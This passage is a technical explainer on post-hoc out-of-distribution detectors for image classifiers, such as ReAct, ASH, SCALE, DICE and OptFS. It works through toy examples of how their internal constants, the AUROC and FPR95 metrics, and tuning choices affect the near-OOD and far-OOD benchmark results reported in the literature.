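# Hyperparameter sensitivity and benchmark tuning in post-hoc out-of-distribution detection

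## How post-hoc detectors work and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the image belongs to none of them. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes a network trained to distinguish certain skin lesions that is then given, in a clinic, a picture of some other skin condition or of skin with no lesion. The network still returns a lesion class, often with high confidence. A detector adds a score for how familiar the image is, which a doctor or a program can use to set aside doubtful cases.

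Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on a finished classifier without changing its weights. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists among the advantages that such a detector needs no retraining, preserves the classifier's accuracy and requires no OOD data beforehand. The last advantage holds only in part, because many post-hoc detectors contain a constant that someone has to set, such as a ceiling on the network's internal activations. Where a detector needed tuning, Krumpl and colleagues used a validation set that included OOD images. Researchers now study whether such tuning inflates published results and whether the chosen value still works on other data.

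### From an image to a score

The trained classifier, or backbone, passes an image through many layers. The second-to-last layer produces the penultimate activations, a list of numbers that summarizes the image. The list has 512 numbers in the small network ResNet-18 and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50. The final layer is linear. For each class, it computes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a bias to get a number called the logit. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

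The simplest detector takes the highest softmax probability as its score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead. For K classes with logits f₁ to f_K it is

energy score = ln(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K)

and a high value means that the image looks in-distribution (ID), that is, like the kind of data the classifier learned from. (Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity; Liu and colleagues flip the sign so that familiar images score high.) The reasoning is that training raises the logit of the correct class on training images, and the sum inside the logarithm depends mostly on the largest logit.

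The softmax loses information that the energy score keeps. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 0, because only the differences between logits count, yet the energy scores are about 10 and 5. Liu and colleagues compare two real images, one from the classifier's own domain and one of a house number, which it had never learned. The highest softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Their full formula also includes a temperature, which divides the logits. Larger temperatures made the two kinds of image harder to separate, so they fix it at 1, and the user has nothing to tune.

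Suppose a toy classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and four penultimate activations. The cat logit is twice the sum of the first two activations, and the dog logit is twice the sum of the last two. Neither logit has a bias term.

- A photograph of a cat produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). The logits are 4 and 0, and the energy score is ln(e^4 + e^0) = ln 55.6 = 4.02.
- A photograph of a car produces (0, 0.2, 2.5, 0). The logits are 0.4 and 5, and the energy score is ln(e^0.4 + e^5) = ln 149.9 = 5.01.

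One very large activation makes the car score as more familiar than the cat. Several detectors try to correct such errors by editing the activations before computing the energy score.

### In-distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), the benchmark that much of this research now uses, defines a distribution as OOD if the regions that hold nearly all of its mass hold almost none of the training distribution's mass. For an animal classifier, an image of a car is OOD because its label is not one of the classifier's classes. Even a very blurry photograph of a dog is not OOD, since "dog" is one of those classes.

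Their benchmark starts from four ID datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very small images in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet-1K contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of those classes so that experiments take less compute. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues fix several OOD test sets and sort them into near-OOD, meant to be hard, and far-OOD, meant to be easier.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
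|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR datasets, the test sets are grouped into near and far by what their images show. The near sets show specific objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets show handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their subjects overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

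That approach doesn't work for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost any photograph resembles one of them. Its OOD sets are instead grouped by measured difficulty, with those on which existing detectors did badly labeled near-OOD. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plant and animal species), Textures, and OpenImage-O (a selection from the Open Images collection).

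The finding that near-OOD is harder on ImageNet therefore follows partly from how the groups were defined. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the plain energy score reaches an AUROC (a measure of separation, explained below) of 75.89 percent on the near group and 89.47 on the far group. On CIFAR-100, where the datasets are grouped by content, the same detector on a ResNet-18 gets 80.91 on the near group and 79.77 on the far group. "Near" and "far" are best read as names for particular lists of datasets. For ImageNet, Krumpl and colleagues add an "extreme" group, made up of MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and a separate group of synthetic images.

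Average scores over these lists also depend on the averaging method. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, report that averaging the near and far groups separately, then averaging the two results, changes CIFAR-100 figures by more than one AUROC point compared with a plain mean over all the datasets. A gap of that size between two papers may therefore come entirely from different averaging methods.

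### AUROC and FPR95 on ten scores

Most results use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores as more in-distribution than a random OOD input. It is 100 percent for perfect separation and 50 percent for random guessing. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95 percent, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its score threshold is set to accept 95 percent of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

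Take five ID images and five OOD images with these scores:

- ID: 10, 8, 7, 6, 4
- OOD: 9, 5, 3, 2, 1

AUROC is the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. There are 25 pairs here. The ID image with score 10 outscores all five OOD images. Those with scores 8, 7 and 6 each outscore four, all except the OOD image with score 9. The one with score 4 outscores three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 20 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 80 percent.

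FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts at least 95 percent of the ID images. With only five ID images, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is set at their lowest score, 4. Two of the five OOD images, the 9 and the 5, also score at least 4, so FPR95 is 40 percent.

FPR95 depends on which class is treated as "positive". Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers differ on whether this is ID or OOD, and that some don't specify it. The definition above treats ID as positive, as Liu and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, which makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95 percent of OOD inputs. On the toy scores, catching all five OOD images means flagging every image with a score up to 9, including four of the five ID images. The same detector on the same images then has an FPR95 of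 80 percent instead of 40. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the score is reversed.

Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are. This is convenient because Krumpl and colleagues treat the share of OOD inputs in a deployed system as unknown, but it also means that users can't learn from either metric what fraction of the alarms will be right.

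AUROC and FPR95 can also rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house-number images as the out-of-distribution data. Replacing the softmax score with the energy score improved FPR95 from 48.49 to 35.59 percent but lowered AUROC from 91.89 to 90.96 percent. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while FPR95 measures it at only one, so a constant chosen for one metric may not be the best for the other.

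### Three kinds of number

A working detector can involve three sorts of adjustable number, and the literature's vocabulary does little to keep them apart.

A detector classifies an input as ID if its finished score is above the decision threshold and as OOD if it is below. Moving the threshold changes which inputs the detector accepts but not their order. If the threshold on the toy scores rises from 4 to 6, the detector accepts four ID images instead of five and one OOD image instead of two. AUROC is still 20 out of 25 because the order of the scores is unchanged. FPR95 is still 40 percent because it uses its own threshold, which is set from the ID scores alone. Adding 100 to every score would also change neither metric, since the order would stay the same and the FPR95 threshold would rise by 100 too.

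This makes the decision threshold the least troublesome of the three for a benchmark, but not for a user, who has to use a single threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that evaluations often let the threshold vary between OOD datasets, which no deployed system could do. They recommend setting one threshold on ID data, or on separate OOD data kept out of the final evaluation, and using it for every dataset. FPR95 with ID as the positive class already does this.

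An internal constant is part of the detector and changes the scores themselves. The standard example is the ceiling that *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) puts on the penultimate activations. The detector reduces any activation above the ceiling to the ceiling, then computes the logits and the energy score from the clipped values. In the toy classifier, a ceiling of 1 leaves the cat's score at 4.02, since none of its activations exceeds 1. The car's activations become (0, 0.2, 1, 0) and its score falls from 5.01 to 2.18, which puts the two in the right order. With a ceiling of 0.1, however, the cat scores 0.91 and the car 0.89, so the detector can hardly tell them apart.

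Clipping changes the order of images because it removes a lot from some and nothing from others. The table shows both metrics recomputed after two reorderings of this kind on the ten toy scores, one helpful and one harmful. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant, like adding a constant, would leave the order and both metrics unchanged.

| Change | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
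|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 9, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 80% | 40% |
| Decision threshold moves from 4 to 6 | 10, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 9, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 80% | 40% |
| Internal constant lowers one OOD score from 9 to 3.5 | 10, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 5, 3.5, 3, 2, 1 | 96% | 20% |
| Internal constant lowers one ID score from 7 to 2.5 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2.5 | 9, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 72% | 60% |

Changes this large can also occur in real experiments. Sun and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and averaged the results over four OOD datasets. With no ceiling on activations, AUROC was 86.17 percent and FPR95 was 58.41 percent. A ceiling at the 90th percentile of ID activations improved these to 92.95 and 31.43 percent. At the 65th percentile, they were 74.14 and 74.62 percent, much worse than without clipping.

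The percentile is easy to confuse with the decision threshold. Sun and colleagues call both the ceiling and the final cut a threshold, and both are set from ID data. The ceiling may be set so that 95 percent of ID activations lie below it, and the cut so that 95 percent of ID images pass. But a researcher must choose the percentile before computing the ceiling from ID data. The percentile is the internal constant, and a researcher who chooses it by comparing results on OOD images has used OOD data.

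The third kind of parameter is fitted in bulk, by an algorithm that sets many numbers at once to separate ID from OOD examples. The algorithm may fit a direction in feature space, which gives each penultimate activation a weight and uses the weighted sum as the score, or it may train a small neural network on the activations. Lee and Kang compare fits of very different sizes: a single constant, a weighted sum of 13 summary statistics, a direction with 1,024 weights, and a network with about 660,000 parameters. All of them change the order of the inputs, as an internal constant does, but they differ in how much they can learn from their OOD examples. A single ceiling can only be raised or lowered, whereas a thousand weights can pick out whatever distinguishes one particular OOD dataset, including features unrelated to unfamiliarity in general.

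Somebody has to choose the value of even a single constant using some data, and no decision threshold can remove this difficulty. The OOD data that the detector will encounter in use are unknown when the value is chosen. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls them "unknown unknowns".

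## The constants inside activation-based detectors

Before computing the energy score, most activation-based detectors edit the penultimate activations, and one removes weights from the classifier's last layer instead.

### Clipping and pruning

ReAct replaces each activation x with min(x, c). Sun and colleagues set the ceiling c at the 90th percentile of ID activations for both CIFAR and ImageNet. On their ResNet-50, c is 0.84 at the 85th percentile, 1.00 at the 90th, 1.50 at the 95th and 2.25 at the 99th, so a few percentile points near the top of the range change the ceiling considerably. They justify clipping by observing that, in the same network, ID images give every unit of the penultimate layer nearly the same average activation, whereas OOD images push a few units far above the rest.

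Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work from the other end and remove the small activations. Their method, ASH, finds the p-th percentile of each image's own activations and sets everything below it to zero. It has three variants, which differ in how they treat the surviving activations:

- ASH-P (pruning) leaves them unchanged.
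- ASH-B (binarizing) sets each of them to s/n, where s is the sum of all activations before pruning and n is the number of survivors.
- ASH-S (scaling) multiplies each of them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum before pruning and s₂ the sum after it.

Raising the percentile therefore makes ReAct change fewer activations but makes ASH remove more. At a percentile of 90, ReAct leaves about 90 percent of ID activations unchanged, while ASH removes 90 percent of each image's activations.

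### Scaling by the shape of the activations

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, keep the scaling step of ASH-S and drop the pruning. Their detector, SCALE, multiplies every activation by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations above the image's p-th percentile)

For ImageNet, p is set to 85. The ratio r depends only on the relative sizes of the entries in the activation vector, because doubling every entry doubles both sums. It is close to 1 when a few entries hold most of the total, and it grows as the total is spread more evenly across the entries.

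Two vectors of ten entries, both with a sum of 20, show what the percentile does:

- Peaked: (0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 2, 5, 10)
- Flat: (1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9)

If the percentile leaves three entries above the cut-off, those entries sum to 17 in the peaked vector and 8.1 in the flat one. The ratios are 20/17 = 1.18 and 20/8.1 = 2.47, so SCALE multiplies the peaked vector by 3.2 and the flat one by 11.8. Higher percentiles leave fewer entries above the cut-off.

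| Entries above the cut-off | Peaked: r | Peaked: multiplier | Flat: r | Flat: multiplier | Flat multiplier ÷ peaked multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.18 | 3.2 | 2.47 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| Two | 1.33 | 3.8 | 3.57 | 35.6 | 9.4 |
| One | 2.00 | 7.4 | 6.90 | 989 | 134 |

The multiplier then competes with the logits. If the last layer's bias terms are small, SCALE multiplies every logit by exp(r), and the energy score is roughly the highest logit times exp(r). In logarithms:

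ln(score) ≈ r + ln(highest logit)

Suppose the peaked vector's highest logit, before scaling, is five times the flat vector's. With three entries above the cut-off, the peaked vector still scores higher, because the flat vector's scaling factor is only 3.6 times as large. With two entries the flat vector scores higher, and with one entry the logits hardly matter. The percentile therefore determines how much the vector's shape affects the score relative to the logits.

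The effect is weaker in real vectors, which have hundreds or thousands of entries. In a ResNet-50, the top 15 percent of activations are about 307 numbers, so no single one dominates the sum. A rough model uses two very long vectors whose entries follow bell curves with the negative values set to zero. The mean of the first curve is two standard deviations above zero, and the mean of the second is one. When SCALE counts the top 30 percent of entries, its scaling factor for the first, flatter vector is 1.6 times its factor for the second. This ratio rises to 2.0 for the top 20 percent and 4.1 for the top 10 percent. The corresponding ratios for the ten-entry vectors were 3.6, 9.4 and 134.

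ReAct also favors the flat vector, but the flat sum is always less than twice the peaked sum, whatever the ceiling. A ceiling of 3 cuts the peaked vector's sum from 20 to 11 and leaves the flat vector's at 20. A ceiling of 1 cuts the peaked sum to 6 and the flat sum to 10. The next table compares these results with those of the other edits. For edits that use a cut-off, three entries lie above it.

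| Edit | Peaked sum | Flat sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| ReAct, ceiling 3 | 11 | 20 |
| ReAct, ceiling 1 | 6 | 10 |
| ASH-P | 17 | 8.1 |
| ASH-B | 20 | 20 |
| ASH-S | 55 | 96 |
| SCALE | 65 | 236 |

Pruning alone favors the peaked vector, because it deletes more than half of the flat one. ASH-B gives both vectors the same sum, so they differ only in which entries survive. ASH-S prunes, which favors the peaked vector, and scales, which favors the flat one, and its result falls between those of ASH-P and SCALE.

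The exponential in ASH-S and SCALE is also a choice, though it is usually not counted as a constant. If ASH-S multiplied the survivors by s₁/s₂ instead of its exponential, the sum would return to its original value of 20. Djurisic and colleagues tried this linear version on ImageNet at p = 90 and got an average FPR95 of 36.72 percent, compared with 22.80 percent for the exponential version.

### The theoretical argument for scaling

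Xu, Chen and colleagues offer a proof that scaling helps and pruning hurts. It rests on two assumptions:

- Penultimate activations follow rectified Gaussian distributions, which are bell curves with every negative value set to zero. ID and OOD images have different curves, with means μ and standard deviations σ of their own.
- The ratio μ/σ is higher for ID images than for OOD images.

Q is the sum of all activations, Q_p is the sum of those above the p-th percentile, and r = Q/Q_p. According to the proposition, Q_p/Q is smaller for ID images than for OOD images over a range of percentiles. ID activations are therefore flatter. Their r is larger, so scaling raises them more, but pruning also removes a larger share of them. Extending this argument to energy scores relies on the idea, taken from the analysis of ReAct, that logits change in proportion to activations.

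The range of percentiles depends on a factor C(p), which must be large enough. C(p) is the average of a standard bell curve's values above its p-th percentile:

C(p) = φ(z_p) / (1 − Φ(z_p))

Here φ is the curve's density, Φ is its cumulative distribution and z_p is its p-th percentile. The published proof approximates 1/(1 + x) as 1 − x, where x is C(p) divided by μ/σ. This is accurate only when x is small, but the proposition is about large values of C(p). For μ/σ = 1 and p = 85, x is 1.55, so 1/(1 + x) is 0.39, while the approximation gives −0.55.

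The proposition survives without the approximation. With γ = μ/σ and p written as a fraction, the exact ratio of expected sums is

Q_p/Q = (1 − p)(γ + C(p)) / (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ))

and this falls as γ rises for every percentile whose cut-off is above zero. Under the two assumptions, then, scaling does favor ID images on average.

The theory does not explain why SCALE's results decline at very high percentiles. Xu, Chen and colleagues link the decline to C(p), which they state starts to fall near the 95th percentile. But under their formula, C(p) keeps rising, from 1.55 at the 85th percentile to 2.06 at the 95th and 2.67 at the 99th. Their other explanation, that r is computed from too few activations to be reliable at high percentiles, is more plausible.

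The assumptions behind the derivation have limited empirical support. To support the Gaussian shape, Xu, Chen and colleagues ran a chi-square test on each image's activations and averaged the p-values. The averages ranged from 0.083 for iNaturalist to 0.296 for ImageNet, all above the usual 0.05 threshold. This means only that the test found no clear departure from a Gaussian. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the assumption of a higher ratio in ID data fails in three of the four main OpenOOD setups.

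The claim about pruning also conflicts with the results for ASH-P. On ImageNet, only deleting the smallest 60 percent of activations lowered the average FPR95 from 58.41 to 50.32 percent. The proposition concerns only sums, but a logit also depends on which activations remain and which weights multiply them.

### Removing weights from the last layer

*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) removes weights from the network's last layer. For each weight, it averages the contribution to the logit (activation times weight) over the ID training images. It keeps the weights with the largest averages, sets the rest to zero and computes the energy score from the resulting logits. The constant p is the fraction of weights removed, which Sun and Li set to 0.9 for CIFAR and 0.7 for ImageNet. The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 × 1,000 weights, or about two million, of which DICE keeps about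 614,000.

A single logit with three weights shows why DICE ranks weights by contribution rather than by size. If the weights are 2, −1 and 3 and the average ID activations are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the average contributions are 2, −0.5 and 0.3, so a typical ID image has a logit of 1.8. An OOD image with activations 0.2, 0.1 and 2 has a much higher logit, 6.3, because it strongly activates a unit that is barely active on ID images. If DICE keeps only the weight with the largest average contribution, the OOD logit falls to 0.4 and the ID logit becomes 2. Keeping the largest weight instead would leave the OOD logit higher, at 6 compared with 0.3 for the ID image.

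Sun and Li compared ways of choosing which weights to remove on ImageNet, removing p = 70 percent of them each time. The average FPR95 was 58.41 percent with no weights removed, 34.75 with DICE, 52.81 when they kept the weights of largest magnitude, and 76.28 when they removed weights at random. The same value of p can therefore lower or raise FPR95, depending on how the weights are chosen. They argue that DICE helps because OOD images produce noisy contributions in units that matter little for ID images, and removing those contributions reduces the variance of the logits.

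### Detectors with several constants

Clipping, pruning and scaling each apply one fixed rule to the activations. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, asked what the best rule would be. They looked for a function g that widens the gap between the average ID activation and the average OOD activation while changing ID activations as little as possible. The solution is

g(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z))

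where p_in(z) and p_out(z) are the densities of activation value z in ID and OOD data, and λ sets the strength of the edit. If a value is twice as common in OOD data as in ID data, the function lowers it by λ. If it is half as common, the function raises it by λ/2.

The difficulty is that nobody knows p_out in advance. From plots of several OOD datasets, Xu, Lian and colleagues concluded that very low and very high activations should be lowered and intermediate ones raised. Their detector, VRA+, approximates this with three constants. It sets activations below α to zero, adds γ to those between α and β, and replaces those above β with β. A simpler version, VRA, omits γ, and with α = 0 it becomes ReAct.

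VRA sets both cut-offs at quantiles of each unit's ID activations. The quantiles chosen for CIFAR were 0.60 and 0.95. Using fixed cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 for all units raised the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 47.12 to 56.35 percent.

Xu, Lian and colleagues also estimated both densities from the ID and OOD data and applied the optimal function directly. This reduced FPR95 on ImageNet to 3.50 percent, compared with 25.49 percent for VRA. Estimating the densities from a random 1 percent of the data still gave 13.09 percent. These are ideal cases because they use the OOD data that the detector is supposed to recognize, but they show how much a flexible function can gain from such data.

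*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives the best editing functions for OOD activations that follow a Gaussian, Laplace or inverse Gaussian distribution, and proposes a three-segment piecewise linear function (PLF) that can approximate all of them. Mondal and colleagues list its seven constants as two breakpoints, two slopes and three vertical offsets. Tuning these constants means making an implicit assumption about the OOD data.

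The number of possible settings grows quickly with the number of constants. Sun and colleagues tried seven percentiles for ReAct. The VRA+ grid has four values for the lower quantile, five for the upper one and six for γ, which makes 120 combinations. Seven values for each of PLF's seven constants would make 823,543. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), which applies ReAct, VRA and PLF to radio signals, warns that a more general function can overfit the tuning data and then do worse on other data.

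### Constants in other kinds of detector

Detectors that don't modify the activations can have internal constants too. Nearest-neighbor scoring (KNN) measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, usually as the distance to the k-th nearest one. If the three nearest training images lie at distances 0.1, 2.0 and 2.1, the image looks close to the training data with k = 1 but far from it with k = 3. Because k is a count, its effect also depends on the number of stored images.

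GEN works on the softmax probabilities and has two constants. In the notation of Guglielmo and Masana, it sorts the probabilities from highest to lowest, takes the first M classes and computes

score = −Σ p^γ (1 − p)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much small probabilities count. With γ = 1, a class with probability 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the sum and a class with probability 0.001 contributes about 0.001. With γ = 0.1, the contributions are 0.87 and 0.50. The class count M therefore matters when γ is small, because hundreds of improbable classes could otherwise outweigh the few probable ones.

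ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax and takes the highest probability as its score. The usual value is T = 1000. At that temperature all K probabilities are close to 1/K, and the highest one is approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (highest logit − average logit)/T)

The score then follows the gap between the highest and average logits, whereas an ordinary softmax score would already be close to 1 for many images.

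ODIN also shifts the input's pixels by a small amount ε, in a direction that raises the network's confidence more for ID images than for OOD images. Sun and Li set ε to 0.004 for CIFAR and 0 for ImageNet, while Djurisic and colleagues used 0.0028 for CIFAR and 0.005 for ImageNet. ODIN's average FPR95 on ImageNet is 56.48 percent in Sun and Li's paper and 50.80 percent in Djurisic and colleagues' paper. Part of that gap has other causes, because the two papers' results for the plain energy score also differ by about one point.

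### Recommended values and the source of the cut-off

The table lists the settings that the original papers recommend, except for ODIN, whose values come from Sun and Li. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used such settings for their own comparison in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and remark that these settings usually optimize performance on existing benchmarks.

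| Detector | Constant | Recommended value | What the cut-off is computed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Clipping percentile | 90 | ID activations |
| ASH-P | Pruning percentile | CIFAR-10: 90; CIFAR-100: 80; ImageNet: 60 | Each input |
| ASH-B | Pruning percentile | CIFAR-10: 95; CIFAR-100: 85; ImageNet: 65 | Each input |
| ASH-S | Pruning percentile | CIFAR-10: 95; CIFAR-100: 90; ImageNet: 90 | Each input |
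| SCALE | Percentile for r | ImageNet: 85 | Each input |
| DICE | Fraction of weights removed | CIFAR: 0.9; ImageNet: 0.7 | Average contributions of ID images |
| VRA | Lower and upper quantile | CIFAR: 0.60 and 0.95 | ID activations of each unit |
| ODIN | Temperature and pixel shift | T = 1000; ε = 0.004 for CIFAR, 0 for ImageNet | None |

ReAct applies the same cut-off, computed from ID data, to every image, so it may clip many activations in one image and none in another. A method that computes the cut-off from each image's own activations removes the same number from every image, however large or small the activations are.

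This difference can reverse the effect of an edit. A fixed lower cut-off of 1.05 removes 3 from the peaked vector's sum of 20 and nothing from the flat vector's. ASH-P with three survivors also removes 3 from the peaked vector, but removes 11.9 from the flat one. This helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting claims. Xu, Lian and colleagues recommend suppressing low activations and use fixed cut-offs, while Xu, Chen and colleagues argue against pruning and have per-input cut-offs in mind.

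On ImageNet, Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH-S at the 90th percentile had an average FPR95 of 22.80 percent with a cut-off computed from each input and 54.74 percent with a single cut-off computed from the training data. The toy vectors illustrate a possible reason. Every entry of the flat vector lies above a fixed cut-off of 1.05, so its r takes the lowest possible value, 1, and the peaked vector gets the larger multiplier. At the 99th percentile, the training-set version has the higher AUROC for both ASH-S and ASH-B in Djurisic and colleagues' results, although they conclude that the per-input version is consistently better.

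The edits also differ in how much they can change a score. ReAct and ASH-P can only lower activations, and ASH-B keeps their sum fixed. SCALE and ASH-S raise them, and the percentile limits how much. At the 85th percentile, the top 15 percent of entries hold at least 15 percent of the sum, so r cannot exceed 1/0.15, about 6.7, and the multiplier cannot exceed 786. The largest possible multiplier is 17 at the 65th percentile and 485 million at the 95th. These limits hold only if no activation is negative, and some networks do produce negative activations.

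ASH and SCALE compute a new cut-off for each image but use the same percentile for all of them. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) varies the percentile too. It changes a few pixels slightly and measures how much the image's largest activations change, which tends to be more for OOD images. It then gives images with stable activations a higher percentile and hence a larger multiplier. This procedure has its own constants, including the size of the pixel change, the number of activations to compare and a weight for combining two measurements. Regmi tunes one constant for each setup.

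## How the cut-off changes near-OOD and far-OOD results

Papers often call a detector sensitive or insensitive to its constant without defining the word. It can refer to either of two quantities:

- The spread is the gap between the best and the worst result over all the values that the researchers tried.
- The default loss is the gap between the best result and the result at the recommended value.

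The spread measures how much performance a user could lose through a careless choice of cut-off, while the default loss is the amount lost by keeping the recommended value.

The spread can be large while the default loss is close to zero. Djurisic and colleagues ran ASH-B on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and averaged the results over four OOD datasets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures). At the recommended percentile, 65, FPR95 is 22.73 percent. In their sweep from 70 to 99, the best FPR95 is 22.39 percent, at 70, and the worst is 45.43 percent, at 99. The spread is therefore 23.04 points, and the default loss is only 0.34 points. In AUROC, the spread is 5.99 points and the default loss is 0.02 points.

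A small default loss proves little if the researchers picked the default from the same results. ASH-S, for example, has a recommended percentile of 90, which is also the best value in its sweep, so its default loss on that sweep is zero. The same would be true of any method whose recommended value is the best in its published sweep.

### How the grid affects the spread

The spread depends on which values the researchers include. The table shows four subsets of the ASH-S sweep, all on the same network and data.

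| Percentiles included | Best and worst FPR95 | Spread in FPR95 | Spread in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 93 | 22.80 and 23.45 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 85 to 95 | 22.80 and 25.97 | 3.17 | 1.37 |
| 70 to 90 | 22.80 and 31.64 | 8.84 | 1.79 |
| 70 to 99 | 22.80 and 40.49 | 17.69 | 6.89 |

Djurisic and colleagues describe performance as relatively steady for cut-offs between 60 and 90, citing a plot of AUROC. That fairly describes the third row's AUROC but not its FPR95, since moving the cut-off from 90 to 70 lets through nearly nine more OOD images in every hundred.

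*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes a stronger claim. Its method, known as OptFS, divides the range of activation values into 100 equal intervals and multiplies the activations in each interval by a factor computed from ID data. The user has to set the two ends of the range, and the method in effect deletes activations outside them. Zhao and colleagues put the ends at the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of the training activations and call the method insensitive to this choice. Their evidence comes from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over eight OOD datasets:

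| Lower and upper percentile | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 42.42 | 87.90 |
| 0.01 and 99.99 | 42.22 | 87.97 |
| 0.05 and 99.95 | 41.97 | 88.04 |
| 0.1 and 99.9 (default) | 41.82 | 88.11 |
| 0.5 and 99.5 | 41.01 | 88.44 |
| 1 and 99 | 41.00 | 88.50 |
| 5 and 95 | 47.85 | 86.41 |
| 10 and 90 | 57.45 | 83.60 |

The default setting's FPR95 is only 0.82 points worse than the best setting's, but the spread across all eight rows of the table is 16.45 points. Six of those rows trim no more than 1 percent from either end, and their spread is just 1.42 points. Using the highest logit without any reshaping gives an FPR95 of 61.56 percent on the same data, so limits at the 10th and 90th percentiles lose about four-fifths of the method's gain at its best setting. The claim of insensitivity, which is based on the same eight rows, holds for small trims around the default but not for the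 whole table.

Nearly all of the drop in performance comes from the upper limit, which falls from 2.28 at the 99th percentile to 1.35 at the 95th. The lower limit is 0.00 even at the 5th percentile because many activations are close to zero. Deleting large activations also changes the features much more than clipping them does. ReAct works well with a ceiling at the 90th percentile because an activation above the ceiling still contributes the ceiling's value.

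The average over eight datasets may hide further changes on individual datasets. At the default limits, OptFS accepts 97.80 percent of the images in ImageNet-O, which are photographs that classifiers tend to mistake for familiar ones, so changing the limits can hardly make FPR95 on that dataset worse.

Some constants have values at which the detector can't work at all. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, propose a detector for vision transformers that uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active. For each class, they average these lists over the training images and keep the L entries with the highest averages. They then rescale the L averages, and the test image's values for the same entries, so that each set sums to one. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the image's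 profile P and the class profile Q:

score = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

A high score means the image looks OOD. Suppose the three highest averages for a class are 6, 3 and 1, and an OOD image has the value 2 in all three places. The score is 0.24 with L = 3 and 0.06 with L = 2. With L = 1, both profiles are just the number 1, so every image with any activation there scores zero and the detector can't distinguish OOD images from in-distribution ones.

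A sweep that starts at L = 1 must therefore include a complete failure, while one limited to larger values may look flat. A flat result is reassuring only if the researchers chose the range before seeing the results or also report what happens outside it.

### Published sweeps for the two groups

The original sweeps for ReAct and ASH contain little information about near-OOD data, because both use the four datasets listed above for ASH-B, and none of these is in OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet. On those datasets, ReAct's FPR95 is 43 points higher at the 65th percentile than at the 90th.

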